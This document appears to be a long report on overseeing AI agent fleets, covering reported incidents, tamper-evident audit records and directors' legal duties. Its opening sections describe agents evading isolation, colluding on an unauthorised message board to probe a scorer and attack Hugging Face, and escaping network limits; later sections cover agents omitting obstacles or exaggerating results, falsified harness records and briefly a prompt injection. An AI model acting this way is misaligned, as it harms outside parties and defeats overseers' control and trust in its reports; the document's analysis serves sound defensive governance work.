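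OpenAI was monitoring the release, so it could respond early. IT Brief New Zealand reported that it halted access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to behave better over long tasks and rebuilt parts of its monitoring. The model then returned to restricted use. This is a good pattern for a company to copy, but few can retrain a model, so most would have to rely on tighter permissions and better monitoring.

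### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the best documented incident, in July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test the hacking skills of several models, including one it had not released. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

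The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that agents most commonly joined the attack to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. Nobody had told them to cooperate, so a map of planned handoffs would have shown no arrows between them.

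Both isolation and monitoring failed. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had been leaving each other messages for months without OpenAI's employees knowing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told the magazine that keeping close watch on agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its highest-risk workloads closely, but acknowledges that this monitoring did not cover every run that used tools. OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that the guardrails in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a control that could have raised the alarm but had not applied it to these agents.

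The companies' accounts of how they noticed the attack only partly agree. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent. It did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports OpenAI's account, in which OpenAI's security team discovered the unusual activity, Hugging Face stopped it on its side, and the two teams then made contact. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates OpenAI's discovery of the attacking agents to 20 July. METR places the start of the attack on 11 July, so OpenAI took about nine days to find out what its agents were doing.

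By then much of the activity had ended. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Its investigation had other limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they examined and could remove confidential information from the report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their scope did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies work.

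OpenAI responded with the July halt, stricter isolation and wider monitoring. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

### A quicker alarm and a slow stop

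On 20 September another OpenAI agent reached the public internet through a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a chatbot. This time the monitoring worked, raising an alert within 15 minutes, and human review followed three minutes later, according to OpenAI's account as reported by 吴 (2026) in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Yet it took two and a half hours to end the run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.

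One agent did limited harm in that time, and OpenAI rated the incident as less severe than the earlier ones. The hypothetical fleet of 1,000 agents would have taken 1.8 million actions. Faster detection would have cut the delay by at most 15 minutes, so it would have been better to invest in faster stopping.

OpenAI's safety argument for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The first assumption was wrong. OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested it by attacking the system again. The pause ended on 1 October. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without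 an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop avoids the delay of waiting for a person to decide. False alarms will sometimes stop a job, which is easier to accept in research than in a payments department.

### What the cases have in common

In all five cases, an agent could access something its task did not require. Replit and Amazon responded with restrictions that software teams have used for decades, and OpenAI says its existing guardrails would have caught the Hugging Face attack. Companies may therefore gain more from applying ordinary controls to every agent than from inventing new ones.

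The agents were also persistent, at least in OpenAI's three cases. The September agent tried other routes without success before it found one that worked. The long-running model kept looking for an hour, and many of the agents in July were stuck on impossible tasks. A run of refused or failed attempts is therefore worth treating as a warning. A company could quarantine an agent after, say, ten refusals in one task, and let agents report without penalty that a task is impossible. The threshold would need adjusting, because a badly written rule may also cause ten refusals for an agent that is doing nothing wrong.

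### How often does this happen?

Five publicised cases are not enough to answer that. The Hugging Face attack became public because a victim outside OpenAI detected and disclosed it. If an agent deletes a company's own files and someone quickly restores them, nobody else is likely to hear about it. Three of the cases also come from a laboratory testing powerful models, some of them unreleased, which behave differently from an agent that files invoices.

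Larger counts are hard to interpret. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, according to unnamed sources. The total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. The article also does not give the number of runs, which is needed to calculate a rate. For example, 20,000 incidents would be 4 percent of 500,000 runs but 0.04 percent of 50 million.

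Mandatory reporting might not fill the gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) explains that developers would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only if these happened outside structured testing. A developer could argue that the Hugging Face attack began in a structured test and so did not have to be reported.

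That attack is one of the few incidents for which a rough rate is available. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, then the 1,200 that used the message board were at most 6 percent of them. Their failures were not independent, because more than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message and later arrivals learned from those already there. The rate is therefore a poor guide to what another fleet would do, since the number might have been far lower without that first message.

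## Which records can prove what the agents did?

Suppose the insurer states that a person approved every payment its agents made in March, and an auditor asks for proof. The insurer might have an ordinary log, a trace, or a record that an outsider can verify:

- **Log:** a list of events in time order, which a system keeps about its own activity. The Payment agent's log might contain a transfer at 14:02.
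- **Trace:** the linked record of one task, which lets the auditor follow the transfer back through Fraud and Document to the claimant's email.
- **Verifiable record:** a log or trace that someone outside the company can check without taking the company's word for it.

Engineers use most agent monitoring tools to find faults, so the tools are designed on the assumption that whoever runs the agents has no reason to falsify the records, which isn't true in a dispute. In the survey by Elsayed and Jones, 76 percent of the 370 executives rated transparent audit trails critical or highly critical, but that phrase would also cover an ordinary trace, which the operator could falsify.

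### What one entry should contain

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose recording eight fields for every action. The table shows these fields for the earlier example in which Maria's purchasing agent delegates a $4,000 payment.

| Field | Entry for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Intent | Pay $4,000 to the supplier |
| Policy check | Allowed under version 12 of the payment rules |
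| Human approval | Maria, 13:58, for one payment of $4,000 to this supplier |
| Execution | The exact transfer request sent to the bank |
| Effect | The bank accepted it and returned a reference number |
| Context | Hash of the invoice; live system, not a test |
| Code | Hashes of the agent's program and tools |
| Delegation | Requested by the purchasing agent, with a link to its own entry and the limits it set |

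The rule version lets an auditor judge a March payment by the March limit, even if the company lowered the limit in April.

The reliability of the approval field depends on which system recorded the approval. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes a click in the agent's own chat window, which the agent records, from an approval that a separate authorisation server issues for a particular recipient and file. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, also says that a click does not amount to authorisation. But the draft's minimum audit fields cover the action and not details such as the recipient, so an entry could meet the minimum and show that Maria approved a payment, but not who was to receive it.

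Separate fields also make records easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and looked for the one relevant policy check. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, while a search of the structured field returned only that check. They acknowledge that the gain partly reflects the search method, and they did not test a mature audit product.

They deliberately leave out the model's written reasoning, because it varies between models, it may contain private information, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to store it. Governance specialists interviewed by Elsayed and Jones wanted it, and one called it a "gold-mine" for debugging. It is less suitable as proof. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A company might keep the reasoning for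 a few weeks to help its engineers, and rely on the other fields in a dispute.

### How far OpenTelemetry has settled

Entries from agents on different platforms will join into one trace only if the platforms use compatible formats. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the main candidate, but they have kept changing. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for monitoring data, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One renamed the field for the model's provider, another added conventions for MCP, and a third changed how tools record the start of an agent.

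In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its GenAI conventions into their own repository so that they could develop separately. The repository still had no official release on 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*), and the conventions were still not stable in October (Fngi, 2026, *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*).

Old and new names are likely to coexist for some time, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says existing tools should not switch versions by default. Fngi warns that a dashboard that filters by one name may silently miss data recorded under another. If half the insurer's agents adopted a new name for tool calls, the dashboard might show half as many payments and no error. The insurer can convert all incoming names to its own fixed set, then compare its payment totals with the bank's.

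Connecting a new framework is also slow. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the substantial engineering work each one requires and a test of whether a team of agents can do much of it. Engineers review the agents' plan and code, which seems wise because the code will record what other agents do.

### How a chain of hashes reveals changes

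An ordinary database lets an administrator edit an old entry without leaving any sign. Linking the entries by their hashes prevents this. Designs differ in detail, but a full version works roughly as follows:

1. The control plane writes the entry in a fixed format, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
2. It combines the entry with a sequence number and the previous entry's hash, then hashes the result. In the formula that *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ), where eᵢ is the content of entry i.
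3. It signs the result with a private key, ideally one that a separate service holds and never releases.
4. After every 100 entries, say, it hashes the entries' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This is the batch's root. The system combines it with the previous batch's root, so that a missing batch leaves a gap.
5. It sends the combined root to someone outside the company.

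If someone changes $4,000 to $40,000 in entry 57, that entry's hash changes, but entry 58 still contains the old hash. An auditor can find the mismatch by recomputing the chain. To confirm that a single entry belongs to a batch of 100, the auditor needs only that entry and about seven hashes, so the company does not have to disclose the other 99 entries.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried. It missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Adding the batches revealed those changes too.

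A chain like this establishes the order of the entries, which key signed them, and whether anyone has altered them since, but not whether an entry was true when the system wrote it or whether the action was wise. The chain would preserve Maria's approval of a payment to a fraudster in the same way as her approval of a real invoice.

### Rewriting the whole chain

An operator who controls both the database and the signing keys can bypass these protections. After changing entry 57, the operator can recompute the hash of every later entry and sign them all again, so that the new chain is consistent throughout. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that this is possible in their product.

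Earlier copies would expose the change. Say the auditor exported the records in April, when the hash of entry 5,000 began with 9f2c. If the operator rewrites entry 57 in May, the June export will have a different hash at entry 5,000, because every hash depends on all the entries before it. The old hash is enough to prove that something changed, but the auditor needs the old entries to find out what changed.

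A copy protects only the entries it covers. If the auditor exports the records once a year, the operator has up to a year to rewrite recent history. Sending out a hash every night shortens that to a day with very little effort, and a hash reveals almost nothing about the business. The recipient must be outside the operator's control because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, outsiders still have to trust the operator if the log is kept in the operator's own systems. An operator could also keep two consistent chains and show each to a different auditor. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, only a root published elsewhere revealed this.

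They publish the roots on a blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries on one of the cheaper networks. They recommend this for organisations that have not agreed on anyone to trust. Two companies that already share an auditor or a timestamping service can use that instead, and the same is enough for most disputes inside one company.

### Actions that nobody recorded

A chain cannot show an action that was never recorded in it. The software that runs an agent, often called a harness, usually writes the only record of what the agent did. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

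They then added a hash chain to one coding agent's records and made the agent's harness falsify the records as it wrote them. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Records can be incomplete even when no one has been dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and prompts the model again for a single call. It records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing rejected replies, and nothing in them indicated a gap.

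Careful reading often misses altered records. Dai and colleagues made one small change in each of 115 records. The best model they tried identified 49 percent of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5 percent of the originals. Panels of three people identified 37 percent of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10 percent of the originals.

A second record, kept outside the harness, worked much better. It logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program that started, and every file that changed. Software then checked each record against the other. Using rules fixed beforehand, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks were all short coding jobs. Someone also had to write rules for each record format, so a company with many kinds of agent would have more rules to write.

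The insurer may already have a second record of the actions that matter most. The bank lists every transfer and the mail gateway lists every email, and no agent can edit either list. Zhao's teaching example shows how an auditor could use such lists. In the example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. Zhao first narrows this to a testable claim that, in March, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm had prior approval for that recipient and file. The mail gateway recorded four external emails with attachments from the agent's account that month.

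| Email | Agent's log | Approval server's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cites an approval | Contains the matching approval | Met the rule |
| Second | Contains only a click in the chat window | Complete, with no approval | Broke the rule |
| Third | Cites no approval | Lost when the firm moved its storage | Cannot tell |
| Fourth | No entry | No matching approval | Cannot tell who sent it |

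The second email alone disproves the claim, but proving it would require evidence about every email, including any that the agent left out of its log. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that signing or hashing the agent's own records cannot supply that evidence. A company therefore needs much better records to show that a control always worked than to show that it failed once.

The service that an agent calls could also sign a receipt for what it received. In the design proposed in *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service encrypts this receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. This would help where the company running the agent is not its owner, but it depends on banks, mail providers and other services agreeing to issue receipts.

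### Agents' accounts of their own work

An agent's summary is weaker evidence than its log, because the model that writes the summary can leave things out. After its evening run, Letter might report that it has written to all the claimants, without mentioning that it could not open 12 of the claims.

Newer models do not reliably avoid this. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it found that in two tests they failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduced the omissions. A company that uses the models elsewhere would have to write and test its own instructions.

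An agent might also exaggerate its results. Suppose the insurer asks an agent for a faster way to sort claims, and its method cuts the average time by 2 percent. If the agent reports this as a major improvement, a manager who reads only that report will overrate the method. The insurer can avoid this by measuring the sorting times itself.

Using another model to audit the records brings a similar risk. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, models that read the records of one set of runs identified the underlying fault in 74 to 91 percent of those runs, so they can save an investigator a lot of time. But they overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An investigator can use a model to find the relevant entries, then check them against records from the bank or the mail gateway.

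### Yearly samples and continuous tests

Auditors have traditionally examined a sample of transactions once a year. In its 2025 review of large financial firms, APRA found that the firms still relied on such methods for AI, although these methods are poorly suited to systems that change over time. Few of the firms had continuous checks that would promptly reveal a failing control or a change in a model's behaviour.

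The arithmetic supports APRA's concern. Letter sends 300 emails a night, or 109,500 a year. Suppose a model update makes 5 percent of them wrong for two weeks, until another update happens to fix the fault. That produces 210 wrong emails. An auditor who checks 100 random emails at the end of the year has about a 17 percent chance of finding one. Someone who checks 20 emails every night has about a 65 percent chance of finding one on the first night of the fault, and about a 96 percent chance by the third.

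Software can go further and compare all 300 amounts with the claims system every night, leaving people to judge the wording of a few. But continuous tests find only the faults someone thought to test for, so a yearly review is still useful for checking whether the tests are the right ones.

### What internal auditors can examine

Much of the work needs only ordinary audit skills. Auditors can match the agents' payments against the bank statement, ask who has access to the signing keys, and check whether each registered owner still works at the company. If the policy rules always give the same result for the same inputs, auditors can recompute an old decision from its recorded inputs. Oswal and Cadeddu publish a separate program that lets a customer verify exported records without using the seller's systems.

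An auditor also has to know what an export leaves out, since valid entries may be only part of the record. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that an export should state the period it covers and be labelled complete only if the system can confirm that it is, a standard their own system did not meet at first.

Most auditors still usually cannot tell why a model chose one action over another, whether a vendor changed the model behind an embedded agent, or what a person understood when approving a request. APRA found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents, and that assurance often came after the firm had started using the system.

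Zhao's advice would help even a team with few specialists. Auditors should agree with the operator beforehand on which records will settle a claim and what would count as a failure. If a necessary record is missing, they should name it and report that they cannot tell whether the claim is true. Otherwise they can easily report "no exceptions found" when a log has been lost.

### What a certificate covers

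ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews. An outside certifier examines these arrangements, usually returns each year for a smaller audit, and renews the certificate every three years.

Certification gives a company a reason to assign responsibilities and keep its risk assessments up to date. But it applies to the management system, within a scope that the company defines. A vendor's certificate might cover the division that builds one product but not the one that runs a customer's agents. Even a certificate covering all the insurer's agents would not show whether a person approved every payment in March. A buyer should ask for the scope and for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the organisation has adopted.

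An accountant can address the March claim more directly in an assurance engagement under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking statements other than past financial accounts. Before accepting the work, the accountant must establish that suitable criteria exist and that the evidence can be obtained. The claim "Our agents are safe" would fail at that stage, while Zhao's narrower claim about emails might pass. Certifiers and accountants still lack a settled standard for the records. Zhao reports that in September 2026 an international standard for AI logging was in its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

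### The cost of recording everything

The records take up little space. Bindschaedler and colleagues needed 512 bytes for each simulated action, compared with 272 for a plain log, and the typical entry took less than 0.05 milliseconds to write. The earlier fleet of 500 agents, taking a combined 100,000 actions a day, would produce about 19 gigabytes of records a year. Keeping everything the agents read, at 50 kilobytes per action, would take about 1.8 terabytes a year, which a large company can still store cheaply.

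Privacy is the harder problem, because a complete record of the insurer's agents would put claimants' medical reports, bank details and letters in one place, where anyone who can search the logs could read them. The insurer may also have to delete a claimant's data, and removing an entry would break the chain.

*aiAuthZ* describes a way round this. The chain contains only the decision and a hash of the content, while the content is stored elsewhere in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still passes its check, and the company can still prove that it made the decision. The hash of a short item such as a date of birth needs extra protection, because anyone can hash every possible date and see which one matches. Adding a long random value before hashing, and erasing that value along with the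 content, prevents this.

Separate encryption keys can also limit what an auditor sees. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every entry its own key, so a company can reveal three entries out of a thousand. But a master key generates a key for each batch, which generates the keys for its entries, so destroying an entry's key does not erase the entry if someone can generate the key again. They also leave open whether erasing entries by destroying keys satisfies data protection law. The answer may depend on what the remaining entries reveal.

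The insurer can avoid some of these problems by recording less. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to test the claim. To check March's payments, the auditor needs the amounts, payees, times and approvals, but not the claimants' medical reports.

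## What do law and regulators expect of a board?

Suppose the insurer's agents pay fraudulent claims for six months before anyone notices. Stockholders and regulators will want to know what the directors did to prevent it. The directors' job is to appoint the chief executive, approve the strategy, decide how much risk the company will accept and check that managers stay within that limit. Managers run the business, so at the insurer they would decide which payments need a person's approval and which agents may read medical reports. The board would make sure that managers had made those decisions and that it would hear if the controls failed.

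A board that meets six times a year cannot examine the 100,000 actions that a fleet of 500 agents might take in a day. It has to rely on reports, which managers usually write. Courts and regulators therefore focus on whether directors arranged to receive the right information and what they did with it, but they differ considerably in how much they demand.

### The Delaware duty of oversight

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed the best-known rules on board oversight. The duty of oversight is known as the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case that arose from a health-care company's illegal payments to doctors. The court held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that can alert them to serious problems.

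In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system or controls. They also breach it if they set these up but then consciously fail to monitor them, for example by ignoring a clear warning sign, or "red flag". In both cases the directors must have known they were not doing their job. The bank in *Stone* had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after failing to report suspicious transactions, but its directors won because they had set up a reasonable system, even though it had not worked.

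The court treated a breach as disloyalty to the company, not carelessness. Delaware lets companies protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross negligence, but not for disloyalty.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Its managers told the board about "operational issues" but decided whether to mention food safety, as JD Supra explains. The company argued that it had followed food safety regulations. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court replied that nominal compliance did not imply that the board itself had a system for monitoring safety. The insurer's directors could be in a similar position if its managers mentioned agents to the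 board only when they saw fit, at least if the insurer's legal compliance depended on the agents' work.

### Two cases against Boeing's directors

Boeing's directors have faced the same kind of claim twice, with different results. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety. In 2021 the court let the claims against the directors proceed but dismissed those against the company's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The settlement brought Boeing $237.5 million and required a safety committee, regular safety reports, and at least three directors with relevant expertise.

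In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair and never put them back. Stockholders sued again, and in August 2026 the same judge dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). By then the board was discussing safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years.

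The stockholders had filled 95 pages with extracts from the board's own reports and argued that nearly every update was a red flag. Zurn disagreed, because most of the updates described continuing risks that managers were already working on. A red flag must warn of lawbreaking or serious harm to the company so clearly that ignoring it implies bad faith. The directors must actually have seen it, and it must point to a problem similar to the one that caused the harm.

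Boeing's manufacturing had failed despite all the reports, so the ruling doesn't show that the board's oversight worked. It does remove one reason some boards may have for avoiding detailed reports on agents, the worry that the reports will give stockholders material for a lawsuit. Zurn refused to turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

### How hard are these claims to win?

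Stockholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, and any money usually goes to the company. They must normally ask the board to sue first. To skip that step, they have to show that too many directors could not decide impartially, for example because those directors would probably be liable themselves. Most cases fail at this point. The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff (quoted in *Duty of Oversight*, 2026).

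Few oversight claims have reached trial. One against Meta's directors, over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, went to trial in July 2025. The stockholders had claimed $8 billion, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight*. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) reported that they settled for $190 million and that the court approved the settlement in April 2026. In March 2026, the Blue Bell case became the first to complete a trial. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, although some of their testimony had surprised the court.

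However, directors cannot count on an early dismissal. In September 2025 the court let most of a claim proceed against former directors and officers of Teligent, a drug company, over their oversight of compliance with drug regulations, according to Bonadurer. Yim, Cohen and colleagues report in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that the judge in another 2025 case, concerning Regions Bank, accepted a whistleblower's complaint as a red flag and held that several weaker warnings could together amount to one. The bank's board did end the unlawful practice, but took a year and a half to do so, apparently so that the bank could find a way to replace the revenue. The judge held that this delay could support a finding of bad faith.

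Yim and colleagues see the Boeing ruling as a return to a narrower view, though they acknowledge that the facts were different. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, advises that liability is rare where a board monitors the company's main legal obligations, responds to what it learns and keeps a record of doing so. The Regions case suggests that a good reporting system would not protect the insurer's directors if they learned that the Fraud agent was unlawfully rejecting claims from one ethnic group and left it running for 18 months because it saved money.

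### Does the duty cover business risk?

Delaware judges distinguish the risk of breaking the law from the ordinary risks of doing business. Directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, but they have wide freedom to decide which business risks are worth taking. Zurn quotes a judge who wrote in a 2022 decision that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though the judge could imagine an exception in an extreme case.

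The 2022 decision concerned the software company SolarWinds, whose systems hackers had broken into. The judge treated how much effort a company puts into stopping outside criminals as a business decision, unless the company has a specific legal obligation. The insurer's situation is similar. If a fraudster hides instructions in an attachment and Letter offers the fraudster $40,000, the loss looks like a business risk. If Letter instead sends the fraudster other claimants' medical details, the insurer has probably broken privacy law. The directors' exposure may therefore be very different in the two cases, even though the weakness in the controls is the same.

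The line is not entirely firm. Zurn's test for a red flag covers warnings that the company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", which could include a ruinous failure that broke no law. Still, a company's dependence on agents does not necessarily bring them under the duty. The risk in *Marchand* was critical to Blue Bell's business, but it also involved food safety rules.

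### Applying the duty to AI

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI as of 14 May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Stockholders have begun to bring related claims in federal court in California. A suit filed in August accuses Apple's directors and executives of knowingly using copyrighted material to develop AI (Law360, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). In November, another suit accused Alphabet's board of ignoring signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints (Law360, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*).

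These are only allegations, and they concern how companies build models, not how they supervise agents. But they are allegations of lawbreaking, so they avoid the difficulty over business risk. Apple is a California corporation, so that case may not reveal much about Delaware law.

In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the fullest discussion of AI and the Delaware duty, law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI doesn't change the legal standard but does change the evidence directors need to show good faith. Companies increasingly use AI to detect fraud, screen complaints and monitor compliance, so AI helps determine which problems reach the board. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning the software never raised, but they can ignore signs that the software has stopped working, which Matera suggests treating as red flags too.

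A sudden fall in the number of alerts or a regulator's inquiry into something the monitoring should have caught might be such a sign. The component in Oswal and Cadeddu's control plane that checked nothing for fifty days would have reported no problems, and a board might have taken this as good news.

Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts, officers and vendors. Matera warns that this protection may be weak if a board adopts an AI system, leaves its supervision entirely to others and never reconsiders that decision. The advice is sound, but it predates the second Boeing ruling, which makes a successful claim look less likely. If managers told the insurer's board that a monitor had missed 5 percent of test cases and that they were repairing it, a judge following Zurn would probably conclude that the reporting system was working. The directors would be at greater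 risk of liability if they knew the monitor had missed actual breaches of the law and did nothing.

### What Australia's regulator expects

A Delaware court looks at a board's conduct after something has gone wrong, but a regulator can demand better oversight beforehand. APRA did so in an April 2026 letter to every institution it regulates, based on its 2025 review.

All the firms APRA reviewed were adopting AI. APRA found that their boards were keen on the benefits, particularly for productivity and customer service, but that many directors were still acquiring the technical knowledge they needed to challenge managers. Boards also relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries, and had not looked closely enough at risks such as unpredictable model behaviour or at how a failure would affect critical operations.

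A board that gets its information mainly from a vendor's slides is unlikely to learn how the product fails, because the vendor wants to keep the customer. Directors could ask their own staff to show them a recent failure, or ask what would happen if the vendor's service stopped for a week.

APRA expects a board, at a minimum, to:

- understand AI well enough to set the company's direction and to challenge and oversee its managers
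- oversee an AI strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite, meaning the amount and kinds of risk it is willing to accept
- make sure that effective monitoring and reporting support the strategy, including for outside suppliers
- have clearly defined triggers for acting promptly when AI does not work as expected

The last item is the most useful for a fleet of agents, because the company must decide what counts as a failure before one happens. The insurer's board might approve a rule that Letter stops if a nightly check finds more than two wrong amounts, and that the risk committee hears about it the next day. Without a trigger, managers under pressure to clear a backlog could keep finding reasons not to stop it.

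A separate attachment sets out what APRA expects of executives. They should keep an inventory of AI tools and uses, assign owners from design to retirement, and keep people involved in high-risk decisions. They also need a credible way to continue critical operations without AI. Some firms depended on one provider for many uses, and few had shown they had tested how they would replace it. APRA criticised firms for treating AI as "just another technology", which had left gaps in how they monitored models after release and retired them.

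In the letter, APRA holds that its existing rules already require firms to manage these risks, and it adds no new AI standard. It warned that it would supervise firms more strictly, and take enforcement action where appropriate, if they failed to manage the risks in proportion to their size and complexity. APRA expects much more of directors than Delaware law does. A board that listened to a vendor twice a year without challenging it might have done enough to defeat a stockholders' claim in Delaware, but it would fall short of what APRA expects.

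### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but it deals with agents in more detail than APRA's letter does. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. It suggests dividing responsibility for agents among four groups:

| Group | Suggested tasks |
|---|---|
| Leaders, including board members | Set goals for the use of agents; define permitted uses and limits on data access; decide the approach to risk and how staff escalate problems |
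| Product teams | Design, test and monitor agents; teach people to use them responsibly |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set minimum safeguards; test agents by attacking them |
| Users | Follow the rules, attend training and report problems |

The leaders' tasks are specific enough for a board to put on an agenda. It could approve a short list of things that no agent may do, such as rejecting a claim without a person's involvement. However, the leaders also include chief executives, managing directors and heads of department, and IMDA does not divide the tasks among them. If the insurer's board decided which databases each agent could read, it would be doing managers' work and would then have to oversee its own decisions. The board would do better to set the overall limits and leave individual permissions to managers.

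IMDA also wants companies to judge whether the risk remaining after their precautions is acceptable, but it does not specify who should decide. For agents that could seriously damage the company, this seems a natural task for the board, since APRA and other financial regulators already expect boards to set the risk appetite.

IMDA recommends that companies buying agents sign contracts that cover security, performance and data protection. If the vendor will not agree to adequate terms, or the company cannot see enough of what an agent does, the company should reconsider the deployment or restrict the agent's access to sensitive data. The framework carries no penalty for ignoring this advice, but after an incident a company could find it awkward to explain why it had skipped precautions that a government agency had published.

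### The EU AI Act after the 2026 revision

The EU AI Act calls a company that uses an AI system a deployer, and it imposes binding duties on deployers of high-risk systems. It classifies systems by purpose, and being an agent does not make a system high-risk. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and setting prices for life and health insurance. Handling insurance claims is not on the list, so the insurer would probably not have these duties for Letter and Payment. It generally would have them for an agent that sorted job applications.

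Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- check that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities if it may pose a serious risk
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
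- inform workers before using the system in their workplace, and inform people if it makes or assists decisions about them

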